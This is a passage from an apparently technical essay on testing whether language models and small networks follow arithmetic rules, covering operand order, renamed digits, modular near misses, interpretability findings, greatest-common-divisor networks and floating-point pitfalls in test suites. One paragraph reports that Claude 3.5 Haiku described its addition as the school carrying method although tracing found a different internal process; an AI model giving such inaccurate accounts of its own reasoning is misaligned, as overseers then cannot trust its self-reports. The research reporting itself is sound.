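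The last column is better evidence. If a model had the same chance of success in both orders, it would be right ten times in one and wrong ten times in the other for fewer than one pair in a million. Llama-3.3-70B did this on 1,771 pairs, so the order of the operands affected its answers. But that is 3.5% of pairs, the highest figure among the seven models compared.

A control would separate the two effects without assuming independence. The evaluator asks for A + B twice, in separate conversations, and counts how often the two replies give different answers. The evaluator then repeats the test with B + A as the second question, and any additional disagreement comes from the order.

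### Renamed digits

Yan and colleagues' most striking result came from replacing the ten digits with letters. They say in their summary that accuracy was 7.5% or less, which is true of Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not of every model they tested.

| Model | Ordinary digits | Renamed digits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.6% | 4.0% |
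| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.2% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with thinking | 99.2% | 56.0% |

The last two are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They did much better than the others but still lost a lot of accuracy.

The prompt gave the models the complete addition table for the letters, instructions for adding column by column, and two worked examples. In one failure, the problem was 1364 + 2638, written as dieh + aeir. The model correctly found that e + i is c (6 + 3 = 9) and then had to add the carry, d. The table lists c + d as du (10), but the model wrote c and carried c. Its final answer was hcvah (49524) instead of huua (4002).

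That is a failure to follow written instructions, but it doesn't necessarily show that the model lacks the rule of addition, because renaming the digits changes two other things. The tokeniser may cut a string such as "dieh" into pieces that don't match its digits, and the model has to keep track of what every letter means. A sum of two 20-digit numbers contains about 60 symbols, including the answer, so a model that adds perfectly but misreads or miswrites 1% of symbols would get only 55% of such sums right. At 4%, it would get 9% right.

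De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, tested two of the same models and got very different results. They replaced each digit with a random string of letters, put spaces between the strings and gave the models a key to the ordinary digits. GPT-4o got 94% of the sums right and DeepSeek-V3 got 100%. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, got 100% and 96%. Each model answered the same five sums ten times, with operands of only three to five digits, and could answer in ordinary digits. The study therefore provides little evidence about long sums, but it shows that renaming the digits need not, by itself, stop these models from adding.

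The choice of symbols mattered much more. In the hardest version, the symbols were words that together formed a question, so that 34825 + 6071 read "what is the capital of France, answer in one word". GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 fell to 40%, DeepSeek-V3 to 88% and o1 to 94%. De Leeuw and colleagues take this as evidence against genuine reasoning in language models. But o1's score is hard to reconcile with that conclusion, and "answer in one word" also gives the model a second instruction.

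Tests of changed notation can use real numeral systems instead of invented symbols. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) wrote 336 calculations in 20 scripts, including Bengali and Thai. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B lost between 66% and 87% of their accuracy on average. They averaged between 77% and 92% accuracy when they only had to convert a number into ordinary digits. The models could mostly read the numbers and could calculate, but they often failed when they had to read the numbers and then calculate with them. Listing which symbol stood for which digit in the prompt helped the most, while naming the script didn't help noticeably.

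Reddy and colleagues also estimated the effect of token count separately, leaving out Gemini because its scores were so low. Each extra token per digit reduced the odds of a right answer by about 18%. After allowing for that, writing the sum in Bengali digits still reduced the odds by almost 90%, so how the tokeniser splits the digits explains only part of the drop.

A model can score well with renamed digits and still be using a shortcut. If it first translates the sum into ordinary digits, any shortcut it uses on ordinary sums will work or fail exactly as before.

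### Giving the model the rules

Yan and colleagues also tested whether explaining column addition in the prompt would help. They report that the explanation lowered Qwen2.5-7B's performance by 29.49%, although their conclusion still gives a figure of up to 81.2%. The smaller figure matches the fall in the model's score for carrying, from 74.5% to an average of about 45% across three versions of the prompt. Another language model, Phi-4, assigned these scores by reading Qwen2.5-7B's written working.

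Scores did not always drop. Llama-3.2-11B's carrying score rose from 17.4% to 19.7% with one version, and Qwen2.5-7B's score stayed at 72.1% when it explained addition in its own words before calculating. The instructions required a particular layout as well as stating the rule, so the drop may reflect the unfamiliar layout more than any inability to use the rule.

The fine-tuning results support Yan and colleagues more strongly. Training on ordinary sums raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on them to 97.2%, but its accuracy on sums with renamed digits fell from 0.6% to zero. Training on renamed sums raised accuracy on those to 30.7% but reduced accuracy on ordinary sums to zero. What the model learned in one notation did not carry over to the other. The drop to zero on ordinary sums is suspicious, though, because the model could add them before fine-tuning and may simply have started answering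 in letters.

### Separating notation from arithmetic

More recent models handle familiar changes of notation fairly well. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) wrote 3,600 word problems and restated their numbers in equivalent forms, such as 1/2 for 0.5, "twelve" for 12, or 200 cm for 2 m. The models tested were two sizes of Qwen3.5 (one in two compressed versions), GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral Small 4. They solved 96.9% to 99.6% of the problems in their original form, and 84.8% to 98.1% in every form.

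Independent slips explain only part of that gap. Given Mistral's accuracy on the original problems, if its slips were independent it would be right in every form about 93% of the time, but the actual figure was 84.8%. Atta-Duncan also found that, with converted units, Mistral got 288 problems right only in the original form and 7 right only in the new one. Random slips would have made those counts roughly equal. Mistral also gave 265 answers that were wrong by an exact power of ten, so the change of units had led to shifted digits.

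Grading can also make correct answers look like failures. Atta-Duncan's first grading program did not recognise answers in scientific notation, such as 8.23 × 10^3, and marked many correct ones wrong until a second pass converted them. When a test renames the digits, the grader should likewise record a correct value in the wrong notation separately from a wrong sum.

The comparison also needs the same sums in each notation. Dalton asked Olmo to write its answers from right to left, but used different sums from those in the standard test, so the difference in scores reflects both the notation and which sums were drawn.

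To test renamed digits, the evaluator should give the model three tasks: adding numbers in ordinary digits, adding the same numbers in the new symbols, and translating those numbers into ordinary digits without adding them. If the model translates both operands correctly 95% of the time and adds correctly 98% of the time, it should get about 93% of the renamed sums right when it can answer in ordinary digits. A much lower score would mean that the model has difficulty combining the two steps.

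## Wrong answers with the right remainder

The product 347 × 286 is 99242. A network that checks only the last digit rejects 99243 but accepts 99252. The second answer is a modular near miss: it is wrong, but it is congruent to the right answer modulo a number m that the evaluator chooses, here 10. If r is the right answer and w the proposed one, w is a modular near miss when

w ≠ r and w − r is a multiple of m.

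Remainders are a likely shortcut because they are easy to compute without long multiplication. The remainder of a product depends only on the remainders of the two numbers multiplied. Take 347 × 286 = 99242. Modulo 10, the two factors leave 7 and 6, and 7 × 6 = 42, so the product must end in 2. Modulo 9, they leave 5 and 7, and 5 × 7 = 35 leaves 8. The digits of 99242 sum to 26, which also leaves 8.

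Each modulus targets a different rival rule.

| Modulus | What the rival checks | Wrong answer it accepts | Off by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Whether the answer is even or odd (its parity) | 99244 | 2 |
| 9 | The digit sum | 99251 | 9 |
| 10 | The last digit | 99252 | 10 |
| 11 | The digits added and subtracted in turn | 99253 | 11 |
| 100 | The last two digits | 99342 | 100 |

Some of these checks overlap. Every multiple of 10 is even, so a network that checks only parity accepts both 99252 and 99244. A network that checks the last digit accepts 99252 but rejects 99244, so the evaluator needs both items to tell the two networks apart.

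The checks also differ in which of a model's own errors they catch. The digit-sum check misses shifted numbers. It catches a single wrong carry, as in the close-carry errors that Bie and colleagues found, because the wrong carry changes the answer by a power of ten, which is never a multiple of 9. The last-digit check misses the wrong carry but catches the shift, unless the shifted number ends in 0.

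### Passing four checks at once

A wrong answer can pass several checks together. To pass modulo 7, 9, 10 and 11, it must differ from the right answer by a multiple of all four numbers. No two of them share a factor greater than 1, so the difference must be a multiple of

7 × 9 × 10 × 11 = 6,930.

Only about one in 6,930 random wrong answers passes all four checks, so an evaluator who wants one has to construct it. For example, subtracting 6,930 from 99242 gives 92312.

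| Answer to 347 × 286 | Modulo 7 | Modulo 9 | Modulo 10 | Modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99242 (right) | 3 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 92312 (near miss) | 3 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 92311 (control) | 2 | 7 | 1 | 10 |

The near miss, 92312, is 7% below the right answer, 99242, but has the same number of digits. Adding 6930 to the right answer instead of subtracting it would give 106172, which has one digit too many. A very rough estimate, 300 × 300 = 90000, doesn't rule out the near miss because it is closer to 92312 than to 99242. A better estimate, 350 × 290 = 101500, is closer to the right answer.

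The control, 92311, is almost exactly as far from the right answer as 92312 but fails all four checks. A network that accepts 92312 and rejects 92311 is probably using remainders, and one that accepts both is probably using size. A single pair is weak evidence, so the evaluator should build many pairs.

No item can pass every check. 92312 has the wrong last two digits, and it isn't a multiple of 13, which the right answer must be because 286 is. A wrong answer that passed a check of the last two digits, as well as the checks 92312 passes, would have to be off by a multiple of 69300. Subtracting 69300 from the right answer, 99242, leaves 29942, which is less than a third of it. Passing more remainder checks therefore usually makes a wrong answer easier to reject by size.

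### A rough size and an exact last digit

Some rivals would produce 92312 themselves when asked to compute the product. For example, a program might compute the four remainders exactly, estimate the product as 90000, and output the nearest number with those remainders, which is 92312. In general, a program that computes the right remainder modulo m this way gets the right answer if its estimate is off by less than m/2. Otherwise its answer is off by a multiple of m.

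At least one language model seems to add small numbers in roughly this way. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using "features", units that often respond to one recognisable property, such as a number ending in 6. They then traced which features led to the answer, 95.

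The features formed separate paths. One combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 to give a sum near 92. Another combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to give a sum ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. If the estimate had been 89, the closest number ending in 5 would have been 85, a wrong answer with the right last digit.

To test this account, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activity of one group of features at a time. When they reversed the "ends in 6" features, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. This suggests that the 9 had replaced the missing 6. But when they reversed the "ends in 9" features, the model answered 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92, and they warn against reading too much into the exact digits. Reversing the features for rough size disrupted the size path but not the last-digit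 path.

The same features also work outside plain sums. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that the features for 6 + 9 were active when the model predicted the year in a citation of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced those features with the ones for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

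These experiments are good evidence that the last digit has its own path, but they cover only a few examples and don't measure how much of the model's accuracy the two paths explain. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that the examples they present are cases where it worked.

The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the researchers had found a different one inside the model, so a model's description of its own arithmetic is weak evidence that it follows the rule.

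### Many heuristics or one algorithm

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) measured how much partial rules like these contribute. They studied how four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, add, subtract, multiply and divide numbers up to 300.

1. They gave the model a problem such as 226 − 68 and replaced the activity of one component with its activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17. If this made the first answer less likely or the second more likely, the component mattered. A few attention heads did, along with most of the blocks of neurons between the attention layers.
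2. They replaced the activity of everything else with its average. The remaining components accounted for 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score it gave to the right answer.
3. They then looked at single neurons in the middle and late layers. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get the right answers.
4. They compared the problems that activated each of these neurons with a list of simple patterns, or heuristics, such as "the answer is between 150 and 180" or "the first number is even". For each operation, 91% of the neurons matched at least one pattern.
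5. They switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. On problems that fitted the heuristic, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%. It generally fell less on other problems.

Each heuristic makes some answers more likely, and the model outputs the answer with the most support. For 226 − 68, the heuristics "between 150 and 180" and "ends in 8" leave 158, 168 and 178. If the other heuristics about size are weak, the model may answer 168, which is a near miss modulo 10 because it has the same last digit as the correct answer, 158.

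The 96% figure applies to the components in the second step, not to the heuristics. The evidence for the heuristics comes from the switching-off experiments. On their account, several heuristics support each answer, so a modest average drop is expected. In another experiment, on Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer that matched a particular problem reduced accuracy almost to zero. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it much less.

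Besides patterns in the digits, the list of heuristics includes remainders modulo 2 to 9, 11, 13 and 15, so checks modulo 7 or 9 are realistic alternatives to the full rule. A neuron matched a heuristic if the pattern held for more than 60% of the problems that activated the neuron most, but this threshold was much easier to meet for some moduli than for others. About half of all problems have an even first number, so a neuron that responds only slightly more to even numbers could pass. Only about one in nine has a first number with a given remainder modulo 9, so a match there is much stronger evidence.

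Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied some of the same models and argued that they do have an algorithm. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. According to their account, each model represents a number as a point on a helix and adds by rotation, much like the small networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113. The helix describes a number a with nine values: a itself, and

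cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The first value gives the number's size. Each of the four pairs gives the number's position on a circle. That position repeats every T steps, so it gives the remainder modulo T.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by giving GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replacing the activity at that number with the helix point for the right one. At the most effective layer, this raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied in the full activity from the right sum. The helix's nine values therefore reproduced about 86% of the full activity's effect. A polynomial with a similar number of terms raised the score by only 3.09. Removing the helix from the model's activity harmed addition about as much as removing all the activity at that layer.

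They also found that about 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough for the model to get 80% of the sums right. When they replaced the inputs to these neurons with formulas built from the same four periods, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. They could not isolate the step that turns two helices into the helix of the sum. The evidence was weaker for Llama3.1-8B, which they suspect uses other methods too.

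Ameisen and colleagues see their results as broadly consistent with both the rotation and heuristic accounts, although some of their features, such as "the sum begins with 9", don't fit the circles. The disagreement is partly about what counts as an algorithm. Which account is right affects how far the method extends, since rotation would apply to every number on the helix, while a heuristic covers only some inputs. But an evaluator can expect similar errors either way, because the last digit and the size of the answer come from partly separate sources.

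### An error of ten without a missed carry

The helix shows why an error of 10 might be easier to make than an error of 1. The table gives the angle between each of three wrong answers and the right answer, 95, on each circle.

| Wrong answer | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 180° | 72° | 36° | 3.6° |
| 93 | 0° | 144° | 72° | 7.2° |
| 85 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 36° |

85 and 95 fall at the same point on three of the four circles, so only the largest circle and the straight line separate them. The circles differ in size, so the angles don't directly predict how often each error occurs, but GPT-J's errors fit the pattern. When it gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time.

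Missing a carry in a two-digit sum also makes the answer 10 too low. If missed carries caused these errors, they should be concentrated in sums whose units digits add up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant sign of this. They found that the model's scores for possible answers rose and fell with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and below the right answer also scored highly. Smaller numbers scored higher overall, which explains why answers were more often too low than too high.

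A result that isn't significant can't rule out some missed carries. But a carry can only be missed in a sum that has one, so if missed carries had caused most of the errors, the difference should have been easy to see. To separate the two causes, a suite should include sums that don't carry. For example, 75 is 10 too low as an answer to 42 + 43, but the error can't be a missed carry because the sum has none.

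Errors that are multiples of ten are common in other models from that period. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), they made up 93% of wrong answers for GPT-J, 73% for Phi-2, 87% for PaLM-2 and 100% for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Random wrong answers would be off by a multiple of ten about one time in ten. The paper suggests that the three closed models also rely on periodic features. This is plausible, but the only evidence is their answers, and any fault that affects only the tens digit or higher digits would produce the same pattern.

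### The useful modulus depends on the model

The internal studies mostly used numbers short enough to fit in one token. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (*Close enough?*, October 2026) looked at the errors of five small models in longer calculations. They gave each model 16,991 multiplications, which included every product of one- and two-digit numbers and random samples of larger ones, up to three digits by four. The models had to answer without written working.

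Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% of the products right, and its wrong answers were off by an average of 1.1%. The model wrote 3,542 wrong tens digits, and 92.7% of them had the same parity as the right digit. If the right answer is 99242, for example, the wrong tens digits with the right parity are 0, 2, 6 and 8. These are four of the nine possible wrong digits, so a wrong digit picked at random would have the right parity about 44% of the time.

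| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Products right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

The tens digit is better evidence than the units digit. Three quarters of random products are even, so a model biased towards even units digits will often get the parity right by luck. When Qwen3.5-2B got the units digit wrong, the digit still had the correct parity 89.8% of the time, but the model's general bias towards even digits would alone give 79.1%.

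Llama and Gemma showed no effect. Bolton and colleagues suggest that these models may be too inaccurate for a pattern to appear. Inaccuracy can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.5-2B got only 26.5% of products of two three-digit numbers right, yet 91% of the wrong hundreds digits in its answers had the right parity. Tokenisation may matter, since Llama reads up to three digits as one token. But Gemma reads one digit at a time, as Qwen does, and putting spaces between the digits for Llama did not produce the effect.

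Bolton and colleagues conclude that Qwen3.5-2B tracks parity more reliably than the exact digit. Remainders modulo 4 could also explain the pattern in the tens column. A number's remainder modulo 4 depends only on its last two digits, and once the units digit is right, the remainder determines whether the tens digit is even or odd. A network that calculated products modulo 4 would therefore show the same pattern without representing the parity of the tens digit separately. The researchers did not examine the models' internal activity, but propose doing so next.

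Either way, an evaluator can choose a useful modulus from the model's errors. If the units digit is right and the tens digit is off by an even amount, the whole answer is off by a multiple of 20. So 99262 resembles Qwen3.5-2B's own errors more than 99252 does. GPT-J's errors on sums suggest a modulus of 10, and the results for Llama and Gemma don't favour 20 over 10.

The best near miss can also change from column to column. Of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits, 64% in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column were off by one, which reverses their parity. These errors look more like noisy carries, although the formula Wen and colleagues used for addition fitted the multiplication errors badly.

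### High accuracy from a few divisors

Small networks trained from scratch can show more exactly what a shortcut based on remainders gets right. In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained transformers to find the largest whole number that divides two given numbers (40 for 160 and 120). The inputs were random pairs of numbers up to a million, written as digits in a chosen base.

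In base 10, the best network got 84.7% of random pairs right. Charton also used a second test with equal numbers of pairs for each greatest common divisor from 1 to 100. On that test, the network could recognise only 13 of the 100 divisors:

1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100.

All of these are products of 2s and 5s, the prime factors of 10, so a number's last digits show whether it is divisible by them. For almost every other pair, the network gave the largest number on this list that divided the right answer. It gave 5 when the right answer was 15, 4 when it was 36, and 1 when it was 7. These wrong answers come from the same kind of shortcut as modular near misses, though they are not modular near misses themselves. Both involve remainders, because a number is divisible by m when its remainder modulo m is 0.

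The shortcut scores well because small common divisors are so frequent. The chance that two large random numbers have greatest common divisor k is

6 / (π²k²),

which is about 61% for k = 1 and 15% for k = 2. The 13 divisors together cover about 84% of random pairs, almost exactly the network's score. A program that always answered 1 would get 61%.

A pair's greatest common divisor doesn't depend on how the numbers are written, but the networks' results did.

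| Base | Prime factors of the base | Random pairs right | Divisors recognised, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | 61.8% | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 81.6% | 7 |
| 10 | 2, 5 | 84.7% | 13 |
| 30 | 2, 3, 5 | 94.7% | 27 |
| 420 | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 96.8% | 38 |

In base 11, the network did barely better than always answering 1. Making the network larger hardly helped. In base 30, a network with 714 million weights scored 93.4%, compared with 93.3% for one with fewer than 300,000.

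Changing the training data helped far more. When Charton included many more small numbers, the base-10 network recognised 48 divisors instead of 13. With the same training, the base-2401 network reached 99.1% accuracy on random pairs and recognised 73 divisors, but it still answered 1 whenever the greatest common divisor was 29 or any larger prime below 100. When Charton also made large divisors more common in training, the best networks recognised 91 divisors.

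A near-miss suite can expose the shortcut by multiplying both numbers by a prime that doesn't divide the base. The greatest common divisor of 20 and 30 is 10. Multiplying both by 3 gives 60 and 90, whose greatest common divisor is 30. By Charton's rules, the original base-10 network would still output 10.

A network's accuracy on random pairs can change greatly while its ability to group them stays about the same. When Charton trained a base-10 network on equal numbers of pairs for each greatest common divisor, its accuracy fell from 81% to 6% after one more round of training and to 4% after another. The number of divisors it got right stayed at about 14. It still put pairs with divisors such as 1, 3, 7 and 9 in one group, but its answer for most of that group changed from 1 to 19 and then to 73. Since 61% of random pairs have a greatest common divisor of 1, that change accounted for most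 of the drop.

Sorting the test inputs by remainder can also show that a network with a low overall score is accurate on some remainders. *Transformers know more than they can tell* (2025) describes networks trained on the Collatz sequence, in which each even number is halved and each odd number is tripled and increased by 1. One network, given numbers in base 11, was right only 37% of the time. Its accuracy was between 96.6% and 99.9% on inputs that left a remainder of 1, 9 or 11 when divided by 16, and below 1% on all other inputs.

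## Rounding, truncation and float drift

A near miss for a whole number must be off by at least one, but a near miss for a real number can be off by an arbitrarily small amount. If that amount is smaller than the rounding error of the computer running the test, rounding can erase the near miss before it reaches the network, produce a wrong label, or make the scoring program accept a wrong answer.

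### How a computer stores a number

Floating-point numbers are a binary version of scientific notation. Each has the form

±1.b₁b₂b₃… × 2^k,

where every b is 0 or 1. The 64-bit format has one bit for the sign, 11 for the exponent and 52 for the digits after the point. The leading 1 needs no storage, so the format has 53 significant binary digits.

The last of these digits is worth 2^(k − 52), so this is the gap between neighbouring values from 2^k to 2^(k+1). The gap is 1 when k is 52 and 2 when k is 53, so the format holds every whole number up to 2^53 and then starts skipping odd ones. Jeon's example of 2 × 10^18 lies between 2^60 and 2^61, where the gap is 2^8 = 256.

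Shorter formats run out much sooner.

| Format | Significant binary digits | Holds every whole number up to | First one missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 53 | 2^53 = 9,007,199,254,740,992 | 9,007,199,254,740,993 |
| 32-bit | 24 | 2^24 = 16,777,216 | 16,777,217 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 2^8 = 256 | 257 |

Developers commonly train language models in bfloat16 because it saves memory. In *When Precision Meets Position*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) shifted the position of every token in a text by the same amount, which in theory shouldn't change how Llama-2-7B's attention works. The attention did change in bfloat16 because of the format's coarseness, and the effect disappeared in 32-bit arithmetic.

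### When a near miss disappears

Near 2 × 10^18, a valid c and the near miss c + 1 round to the same 64-bit float in 255 of every 256 cases. A network that receives its numbers as 64-bit floats then gives both items the same answer and gets exactly one right, so the error is not evidence about what it has learned.

The evaluator should therefore run a check before any test: encode both items exactly as the network will receive them and compare the results. If every value matches, the pair has to go. The check should include every step on the way in:

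- **Loading the file.** Some programs convert long numbers to floating point without warning. Jeon made the loader read every number as text to prevent this.
- **Scaling.** Squeezing a wide range of numbers into a small interval can merge neighbours.
- **Normalisation.** Many networks rescale their internal vectors to a standard size. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, tried giving each digit its own entry in a vector, and found that 999 and 888 became almost indistinguishable after this step, because one vector is just a longer version of the other.

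The order of subtraction and conversion also matters. In Jeon's triples, c is always b + 1. If a program subtracts b from c in exact arithmetic and then converts the result, the network receives 1 for a valid triple and 2 for the near miss, however large the numbers are. If the program converts first, the difference is usually lost.

### Digit tokens and single values

Digit tokens avoid the problem, even when the network runs in bfloat16, because two different whole numbers always differ in at least one token. Jeon's digit-reading network trained on sizes up to 10^3 and scored 99.1% at around 10^50, where a tree-based model given numerical features performed at chance.

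Golkar, Pettee and colleagues (2023) designed the xVal method for scientific data, where nearby numbers should usually produce nearby answers. It encodes a number by multiplying one learned vector by the number's value. On products of two three-digit numbers, its predictions accounted for 99.86% of the variation in the right answers, which still leaves a typical error of about 8,000 if the factors are spread evenly.

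Golkar and colleagues also had their networks look up a number in a short list and copy it, which needs no arithmetic. xVal had the smallest average squared error of the three encodings they compared, but the network using it got only 6% of the numbers right to three significant figures. A network with a separate token for every three-figure number got 99.9% right.

Zhou and colleagues' method, FoNE, gives each digit a position on a circle, much like the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found inside language models. For 4.17 it uses circles that repeat every 10, every 1 and every 0.1. On the circle that repeats every 10, 4.17 and 4.18 are only 0.36° apart, but on the one that repeats every 0.1 they are 36° apart, so the last digit stays distinct. Zhou and colleagues trained networks from scratch with four encodings and scored them by exact match, after rounding xVal's predictions.

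| Encoding | Decimal addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoNE | 100% | 100% | 98.56% |
| One token per digit | 99.85% | 99.71% | 81.21% |
| Llama 3.2's tokens | 97.94% | 91.66% | 8.05% |
| xVal | 0.44% | 3.41% | 0% |

These numbers had at most six digits. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) used numbers with up to 15 significant digits, ranging from about 10^-14 to 10^15, and trained one network on several tasks at once. FoNE's exact-match score fell to 76.7% on addition and 16.4% on multiplication. Their encoding, which gives the network each of the 64 bits separately, reached 97.7% and 97.8%. They argue that FoNE's circles make addition easy because angles add, but that a network has to recover the digits before it can multiply. An encoding can therefore keep two numbers distinct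 and still make the rule hard to learn, and the encoding check won't detect this.

### Float drift and truncation

Float drift is a tiny relative change to a number, about the size of a rounding error in computer arithmetic. Jeon multiplies c by 1 + 10^-15. Truncation cuts off digits without rounding. Jeon's version drops the last digit of a whole number, so 123 becomes 12, which a network can reject by size alone. A subtler version for real numbers keeps a fixed number of decimal places. For example, 2/3 rounds to 0.6667 at four places but truncates to 0.6666. This tests for a network that calculates correctly but never rounds up. The fraction 1/3 can't test this because it gives 0.3333 either way.

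To survive encoding, a drift has to be larger than the gap between neighbouring values in the number format. A relative drift of 10^-15 spans between four and nine gaps in the 64-bit format, so it normally survives, but it vanishes in the 32-bit format. It can also vanish when the rule is about whole numbers. For example, the drift changes 13 to 13.000000000000013, and a program that then rounds to a whole number turns the intended near miss back into a valid item.

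The drift must also be larger than the rounding error in the reference calculation, which supplies the answers treated as correct. Each multiplication in 64-bit arithmetic can be wrong by about 1.1 × 10^-16 of its result. Multiplying 11 numbers takes ten multiplications, so the errors can add up to about 1.1 × 10^-15 of the product. This is more than Jeon's drift, so the drifted answer could be closer to the true product than the reference answer is.

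The evaluator can set the size as follows:

1. Compute a sample of answers in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, and again with 50 digits.
2. Find the largest relative difference between the two.
3. Make the drift at least ten times that large, or use the 50-digit answers as labels, in which case the drift can be much smaller.
4. Run the encoding check on the finished pairs.

Step 2 matters because errors can be far larger than 10^-16 when numbers nearly cancel. Kreitner and colleagues give the example of the mean of 10^14, 10^-5 and −10^14. Python's ordinary arithmetic returns 0, because 10^-5 is too small to change 10^14, but the right answer is about 3.3 × 10^-6. They excluded such cases from their data.

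Rounding can produce wrong labels even when the format stores every input exactly. The numbers 2,000,001, 2,000,002,000,000 and 2,000,002,000,001 satisfy a² + b² = c², and all three are well below 2^53, so 64-bit floating point stores them exactly. But c² is about 4 × 10^24, where neighbouring 64-bit floating-point values are more than 500 million apart. A program that computes both sides this way gets two different results and rejects the triple. If the first number is 1,999,980 instead, the triple no longer satisfies the equation, but the program accepts it. Exact integer arithmetic labels both triples correctly.

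### 9.11 and 9.9

Several language models have ranked 9.11 above 9.9. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this error to the tokeniser, which often splits 9.11 into 9, a point and 11, so that the model compares 11 with 9. Precision isn't the problem, since 9.11 and 9.9 differ by 0.79.

Tokenization can't be the whole explanation. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) quotes an answer from Qwen2.5-7B that 9.11 is larger than 9.8 because 11 is greater than 8. Qwen models read one digit at a time, so a single token for 11 can't have caused the error. The model may have been following a convention from elsewhere, such as the numbering of book sections, where 9.11 comes after 9.8. The failure may also depend on the format of the prompt, which is the hypothesis *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) investigates in Llama-3.1-8B.

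A model may compare decimals by treating the digits after the point as whole numbers. Comparing 9.11 with 9.9 exposes this rule, because it wrongly makes 9.11 larger. Comparing 9.11 with 9.90 doesn't expose it, because 90 is more than 11 and the rule gives the right answer. Since 9.9 and 9.90 are equal, a model that gets only the second comparison right has trouble with the notation.

Leading models now make few errors when comparing ordinary decimals. Kreitner and colleagues asked eight models from 2025 to pick the largest or smallest of two to five numbers, many of which shared their first digits. GPT-5 with long reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Pro got all 500 questions right, and the lowest score was 95.8%.

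Mixed notation still caused errors in some models. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. GPT-4.1 got 94.2% right. Seven models with 7 or 8 billion weights got between 50% and 70%, and two of these nearly always chose the second number. When both numbers were in the same notation, the models made no errors.

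Yuchi and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on the smaller models' internal activity, and these identified the larger number at least 93.5% of the time. The information was therefore present, but the models may not have used it. Training the models on the task raised their average score from 57% to 92%, so most of the difficulty was easy to fix.

### How much error a score forgives

A suite with distinct inputs and exact labels can still fail to distinguish a rule from an approximation if its scoring is too lenient. The product 347 × 286 is 99242. A 1% tolerance accepts every whole number from 98250 to 100234, including all the near misses built to match the product's parity, digit sum or last digits. It would also accept many of the wrong products from Qwen3.5-2B, which were off by 1.1% on average.

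Kreitner and colleagues use a score that measures roughly what share of the digits are right before the first error. For a right answer y and a model's answer ŷ, it is

−log₁₀(|ŷ − y| / (|ŷ| + |y|)) / 15,

with a maximum of 1. An answer that is off by 1% scores about 0.15, so the measure is much stricter than a 1% tolerance. But it still can't detect the smallest near misses. If the right answer is 600,000,000,000,000 and the model's answer is one higher, the score is a perfect 1.

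The choice of score can also reverse a ranking. On addition, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 99.6% by this measure with minimal reasoning and 97.4% with long reasoning. By exact match to 15 significant digits, which is the relevant score for a near-miss suite, it got 82.2% with minimal reasoning and 91.0% with long reasoning. It made more errors with minimal reasoning, but they were smaller.

### A success criterion for arithmetic units

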